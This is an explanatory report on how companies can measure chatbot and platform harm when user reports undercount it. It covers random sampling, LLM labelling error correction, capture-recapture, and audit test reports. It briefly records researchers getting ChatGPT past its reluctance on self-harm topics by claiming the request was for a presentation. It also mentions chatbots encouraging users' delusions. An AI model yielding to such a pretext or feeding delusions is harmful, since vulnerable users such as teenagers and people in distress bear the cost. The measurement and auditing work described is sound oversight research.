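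Fixing software flaws can lag far behind finding them, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows. The project began in April 2026 and uses the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, reported criticism from the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public record after seven months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that nearly 12,000 of the findings, but just 15 of the fixes, had appeared since September.

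Dividing 217 by 37,966 would understate the repair rate, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic reported in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but people had been able to review only about 6,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's analysis, found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading. It also noted that the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products.

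Human review was therefore a bottleneck for both Anthropic and the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's new scanning service leaves more of the checking to the projects that sign up. VulnCheck also says that curl concluded that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

### Whether slow replies drive skilled people away

Nobody appears to have measured whether the longer queues of 2026 are driving away skilled researchers. The complaints bug hunters made to Akgul and colleagues are a reason to expect it, but those hunters were still active and were describing programmes from before the surge.

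Stenberg's figures suggest that a company might not notice if a skilled reporter stopped reporting. In the first five and a half years of curl's bounties, 27 people earned 69 rewards, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. Those 25 reports were about 5% of all the reports curl received but 36% of those that earned a reward. If he had lost patience at the start, the number of reports would hardly have changed, but curl could have missed more than a third of the flaws it paid for. Other people might have found some of them eventually.

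Stenberg expected to lose some highly skilled researchers when the payments ended, though he believed the best would keep reporting. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports that curl saw no drop in submissions afterwards. But newcomers with AI tools could have replaced experienced researchers without changing the total. Curl is also a poor test of the effect of slow replies because it had replied unusually quickly. Up to 2024, its median time to a first response was under an hour, and it had never missed its 24-hour target.

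Bounty platforms could use their own records to check whether hunters who waited longer for a response were less likely to submit again. This comparison would have the same weakness as the FixMyStreet study, since careful reporters may both get faster answers and keep reporting. A platform could avoid this by randomly choosing which hunters get regular updates while their reports are waiting, then comparing how many valid flaws each group submits over the following year.

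## How to measure harm when reports cannot be trusted

To measure harm without waiting for complaints, companies can check a sample of conversations or ask users what happened to them. They can sometimes also use overlaps between reports to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Other methods measure only how a company handles the reports it gets. These may help explain why the number of reports is falling, but they can't show how much harm there is.

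### Sampling conversations at random

When a company picks conversations at random and checks every one, the result doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. If reviewers find 100 harmful conversations in a random sample of 100,000, the estimated prevalence is 0.1%. For a prevalence *p* and a sample of *n* conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

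The margin of error here is 0.02 percentage points, so the true rate of harmful conversations is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. A sample of 1,000 would be nearly useless, because there's a 37% chance that it would contain no harmful conversations.

Reading 100,000 conversations by hand is slow, so companies have started using AI models to do most of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a particular rule.

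To find more of the rare cases, the system is more likely to sample posts that many people have seen and that a safety model scores as risky. It corrects for this in the estimate, where a post that was ten times as likely as another to be sampled counts a tenth as much. Using the risk scores gave Pinterest 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts in samples of the same size. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the rule, the system can detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%.

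At Pinterest, the prevalence of harmful content was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports. Fatigue could weaken that link, but so could other factors, such as one that Dobi and colleagues point out. Some people don't report harmful content because they went looking for it.

The model that labels the posts also makes mistakes. If it catches a share *r* of the harmful items and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the company will measure:

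measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a model that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones gives a figure of 0.19%, almost double the truth. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces about as many false alarms as real cases. A company that knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

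true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

This recovers the true rate of 0.1%, but it requires a very accurate value of *f*. If the model flags only 0.05% of harmless items and the company believes it flags 0.1%, the corrected figure will be 0.04%, less than half the true rate. Hand-checking 10,000 harmless items would turn up only five to ten false alarms, too few to show which value of *f* is right. Pinterest compares its model's labels with the majority vote of three people before it launches a new measure, and keeps sending a random selection of items to human reviewers afterwards.

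Conversations may be harder to label than pictures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked customer-facing agents' work in multi-turn conversations, and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault. If a judge that weak flagged 10% of conversations, the true share with faults would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raised false alarms. In one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can turn zero flags into an estimate. These were faults in handling transactions, so the figures don't carry over to delusions or self-harm. But a lab whose judge finds almost no harm should first check that the judge can recognise harm.

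### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

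For every million weekly users, that means about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

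OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its methods improve. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement doesn't give the system's error rates or a margin of error, so outsiders can't correct the estimates themselves.

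Dividing the number of user reports by these estimates would not give a reporting rate either, because the estimates count people in distress. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To measure harm, OpenAI would also have to judge how ChatGPT responded to them. OpenAI does measure how often ChatGPT's answers fall short of the company's standards, and said that an update had cut such answers by 65% to 80%, but it published only that relative change.

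Repeated estimates could still help reveal reporting fatigue. If signs of distress stayed level for a year while reports about distress halved, OpenAI would have reason to suspect that users had stopped reporting. The comparison would work only if the method stayed the same, and OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Pinterest deals with this problem by periodically relabelling older samples under its new rules.

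Outside researchers can't draw a random sample of private chats, so *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had to rely on people volunteering their own conversations, and its recruitment channels reached few people. The paper calls for companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm.

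### Asking users

Researchers choose whom to survey, so they can reach people who never filed a report. The Instagram survey that Béjar helped publicise worked this way. An AI company could ask a random sample of users whether an answer had harmed them in the past week, and whether they had reported the most recent case.

Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 people surveyed had noticed a harm and 40 of those 1,000 had reported it. The estimated reporting rate would be 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Repeating the survey every few months would show whether the rate was falling, which is the most direct test of fatigue. But with this sample size, the company could miss a fall from 4% to 3%.

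Surveys undercount harm when people forget minor incidents and overcount it when people remember a bad experience from last month as if it had happened last week. Asking about a shorter period reduces forgetting but leaves fewer incidents to count. Researchers who interview the same people repeatedly can discard any incident that someone already described in the previous interview. A company could also survey people whose reports it has on file to see how many remember sending one.

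Surveys work less well for rare and severe harms. If 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, a survey of 10,000 users would include about seven of them, assuming they were as likely as anyone else to respond. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* warns that surveys seriously undercount rare, stigmatised and vulnerable groups. Someone who still believes a delusion encouraged by a chatbot would also say that nothing had gone wrong. Asking relatives might identify some of these cases, though many won't know what happened in a private chat.

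*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports gathered through a survey by the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots. Researchers can use such reports to learn what the harm looks like and how people came to recognise it, but not to estimate how common it is, because users who had no such experience aren't counted.

### Matching two lists

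Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method can estimate unreported harm from the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents.

Suppose user reports list 400 incidents and an independent search of conversations lists 300, with 30 incidents on both lists. The reports include 30 of the 300 incidents found by the search, or 10%. If they also include 10% of all incidents, the total is about 4,000:

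total = 400 × 300 ÷ 30 = 4,000

The Chapman estimator, a version that corrects for a small bias, adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which gives about 3,890. Its standard margin of error gives a range of roughly 2,700 to 5,100. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the 30 incidents that appear on both lists. With only three, it would be far less reliable.

Health researchers have used this method to check voluntary reporting. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* compared France's database of reported drug side effects with hospital records. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* estimated that routine telephone surveillance in one Italian region had found only about 14% of cases of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness that can be a sign of polio.

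The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. This is unlikely to be true of harm from AI, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both users and investigators to notice. Imagine that 1,000 of the 4,000 incidents are obvious and 3,000 are subtle:

| | Obvious incidents | Subtle incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
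| Users report | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| The search finds | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| On both lists | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The lists are as long as before but now share 74 incidents, so the estimate falls to about 1,600. Both lists miss most of the subtle incidents, but the large overlap among obvious ones lowers the estimate of how many incidents of any kind are missing.

The same error occurs when one list feeds the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, used lists of people in England with drug problems who had been treated, arrested for possession or on probation. Courts and police often refer people on one list to a service that puts them on another, which is like setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second.

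The lists contained 192,551 people. Jones and colleagues tried to allow for links between the lists, but four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000, with no way to tell from the data which was right. Investigators at an AI company often look for more conversations like one a user reported, and adding their findings to the second list would create a similar problem.

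The solution is to make one of the lists a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported some recurrences, and staff checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to estimate how many the reports had missed.

An AI company could do the same with conversations. Suppose it has a million conversations and 400 valid reports about them, and checks a random 1%. It finds 40 harmful conversations, of which users had reported four. The other 36 represent about 3,600 unreported cases:

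total = reported cases + unreported cases in the sample ÷ share sampled = 400 + 36 ÷ 0.01 = 4,000

The reports don't need to be representative for this to work. They add little precision here, reducing the margin of error from about 1,230 to 1,170, because users reported so few of the incidents. They are mainly useful for showing that users reported about 10% of the harm. That percentage combines how often people notice harm with how often they report it, so the company would need a survey to separate the two.

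*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being chosen can't influence who volunteers. With a chatbot, a warning shown to users after a random check might prompt some of them to report.

Matching the lists can also be difficult. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, describe how errors in records hide genuine matches. If the company in the first example overlooked five of the 30 shared incidents, its estimate would rise from 4,000 to 4,800. Allan Brooks described his experience to OpenAI in an email, so to match his report, somebody would have had to connect that email to his account and then to a conversation. The two lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of harm, but a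 user who reports "it lied to me" may mean something the company's search didn't cover.

### Counting repeat reports

Liu and colleagues needed only one list to measure how quickly New Yorkers report damaged trees. Once somebody has reported a fallen branch, the city knows that it exists, and the rate at which other people report it shows how readily residents complain about that kind of problem:

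reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total time during which people could have made them

Each branch's clock starts at the first report and stops when the city inspects or repairs the damage, or after a fixed limit. With 60 repeat reports over 600 incident-days, the rate is 0.1 reports a day. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that somebody reports an incident lasting five days is:

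1 − e^(−0.1 × 5) = 39%

The other 61% of such incidents would disappear without a report. The calculation has to leave out each incident's first report, because an incident enters the city's records only when someone reports it. If the 600 days covered 100 incidents, including their first reports would raise the rate to 0.27 a day and the apparent chance of a report from 39% to 74%.

Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition goes unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the averages were 111 and 221 days. They also proved that without repeat reports, the city's data can't show whether a place has few problems or few people reporting them.

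The method rarely works for private chats, which usually have only one witness. If Brooks writes to OpenAI three times, that shows how persistent he is but doesn't help estimate how likely other users are to report something similar. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat, where potential reporters are likely to talk to each other.

The method could work for shared ChatGPT conversations, customised chatbots and the images that Grok posted publicly, because strangers can report all of these independently. A company would have to remove repeat reports from the same person and reports from organised campaigns. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the method for software bugs, so a lab could count how many researchers report a flaw it already knows about. That count would indicate how quickly outsiders find and report similar flaws,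 provided the first researcher hadn't told the others. The company's list would still underrepresent flaws that are hard to find, because it would contain only those that somebody had already found.

### Filing test reports

Auditors can test a company by creating problems themselves, reporting them and recording what happens. They know what each problem is and when they reported it, so they can measure the share of reports that get an answer and the time to a decision without relying on the company's records.

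In 2025, Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, posed as teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned strangers on Instagram to test its safety tools for teenagers. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, covers 47 of the 53 tools and features on Meta's list. The testers rated 30 red because the tool no longer existed or someone could get around it in under three minutes. Nine offered some protection but had serious limitations, and eight worked as advertised.

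Most of these tests covered protections such as message filters, not what happened after a report. They did show that teenagers still had no quick or effective way to report sexualised messages. Fairplay and its partners were campaigning for stricter regulation, but they published their scoring rules and kept screen recordings, so others can dispute individual ratings. They acknowledge that the tests can't show how often teenagers come to harm, and recommend large surveys to measure it.

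Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran a smaller test of how OpenAI handles reports. They created a ChatGPT account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, about self-harm and eating disorders. When ChatGPT was reluctant to answer, they sometimes told it the material was for a presentation. On 17 September 2025 they reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's web form, one at a time. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in the next two weeks, and it didn't identify which report it was about.

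If OpenAI had treated the 20 reports separately, one reply would be consistent with an overall response rate of about 0.1% to 25%. But all 20 came from one account on one day, so staff may have handled them as a group and meant the reply to cover them all. European law may not have required a decision on each report, since the answers came from private conversations. Even so, the girl could not have known whether anyone had read the other 19. A better test would spread a few hundred reports across many accounts, several weeks and different kinds of harm.

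Comparing two reporting routes can show more than testing one. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of imaginary people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as nudity shared without consent. X removed all of the first group within 25 hours and none of the second within three weeks. Since both groups contained the same kind of image, this suggests that the type of report made the difference. The researchers attribute the difference to copyright law, which obliges platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

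The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit now applies (Hindi, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, 2026), so repeating the test would show whether X's response has changed.

Test reports take up reviewers' time, and a realistic message about suicide could prompt an emergency response to someone who doesn't exist. Li and colleagues limited the reach of their posts and used invented people so that no real victim would be exposed. An AI company testing its own staff could tell a senior manager in advance and withdraw each test once a reviewer had decided.

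### Answering some reporters at random

None of these methods shows whether a lack of replies caused people to stop reporting. An AI company could find out by randomly choosing which reporters receive a proper answer and counting how many reports each person sends later, as the Kampala researchers did with neighbourhoods.

The company should give every report the same review and vary only what it tells the people who reported. One group could receive the usual response, a second an automatic thank-you, and a third the decision and the reason for it. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether acknowledgement is enough, which the Kampala study couldn't establish. Where the law requires the company to tell people its decision, as EU law does for reports of illegal content, every group would have to receive it. The company could still vary extras, such as a later message explaining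 what it had changed.

The main outcome should be the number of valid reports each person sends over, say, the next 90 days, since answering people may also encourage poor reports. For a simpler yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group who send another valid report. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the standard Dobi and colleagues use. If 10% of people whose reports go unanswered normally send another valid one, the company would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise to 12%, and 14,700 to detect a rise to 11%.

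Suppose a trial has 4,000 people in each group, and 12% of those who receive answers report again, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the company leaves 50,000 reporters unanswered every quarter, it loses about 1,000 repeat reporters, or 2% of 50,000. The trial's margin of error would put the loss between roughly 300 and 1,700.

This would miss people who never report because friends have told them it's pointless. Researchers would also need to check that any difference in reports came from willingness to report and not from how much people used the product. Someone who gets a helpful answer may keep using the chatbot and encounter more harm to report. To measure the reporting rate itself, researchers could survey both groups afterward about what harms they had noticed and how many they had reported. The survey should include people who had stopped using the product.

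### What to publish beside a report total

Four additional figures would make a published report total much easier to interpret. The first two are the answered share and the median time to a decision. The repeat-reporter rate is the share of people who send another report within a fixed period, such as 90 days, and the last figure is an estimate of prevalence that doesn't rely on reports. This invented example shows two ways in which reports might fall from 1,000 to 600:

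| | Last year | This year, if users gave up | This year, if harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Answered share | 80% | 40% | 85% |
| Median time to a decision | 3 days | 21 days | 3 days |
| Repeat-reporter rate | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Prevalence in a random sample | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.06% |

The repeat-reporter rate falls both when people tire of reporting and when they have less to complain about. Only the prevalence estimate shows directly whether harm fell. The answered share and decision time help explain why people might have stopped reporting.

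Each figure needs a strict definition. The share of reports answered should exclude those closed by software at a deadline, a practice Human Rights Myanmar suspected Facebook of using. A median decision time based only on completed decisions would look short if the company never decided the hardest cases, so the company should also publish how many reports are still open after 30 days. The prevalence estimate should come with its margin of error and the classifier's error rates.

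The transparency reports that European law requires already include the median time to act. Fairplay wants Meta to reveal how often teenagers report the harms they experience, how often the company acts, and whether the reporting tool helped.

Companies may be reluctant to publish prevalence even when they measure it. Pinterest, for example, keeps absolute levels confidential for sensitive subjects. It could still publish an index that starts at 100 and rises or falls with prevalence, which would let outsiders see whether harm and reports were moving in the same direction.

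Privacy is a stronger objection for AI companies than for Pinterest, whose system examines posts but not who made them. A private chat can identify its author even without a name. AI models can do most of the labelling, as in the Claude study, but people still have to check some conversations to measure the models' errors. Checking only conversations from users who consent would protect privacy but could make the sample unrepresentative.

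Pinterest also never uses these labels to take action against anyone. An AI company might find that rule hard to keep if its random sample included someone who seemed to be planning suicide. It would have to decide in advance whether reviewers could intervene, and tell users what it decided. If OpenAI encrypts chats so that it can't read them, it may have to rely more on surveys and test reports.

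Sampling has become much cheaper because AI labelling costs about 95% less per label than human review, as Dobi and colleagues report. Chats can cost more to label than posts, though, because they can be far longer. Brooks's million-word conversation contains roughly as much text as Pinterest's model processes for nearly 400 posts. A lab could limit the cost by sampling once a quarter instead of every day, or by checking excerpts, at the risk of missing harm that builds up slowly.

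A company can calculate the other three figures without reading any more private chats. It needs only its records of who sent each report, when they sent it and when someone made a decision.
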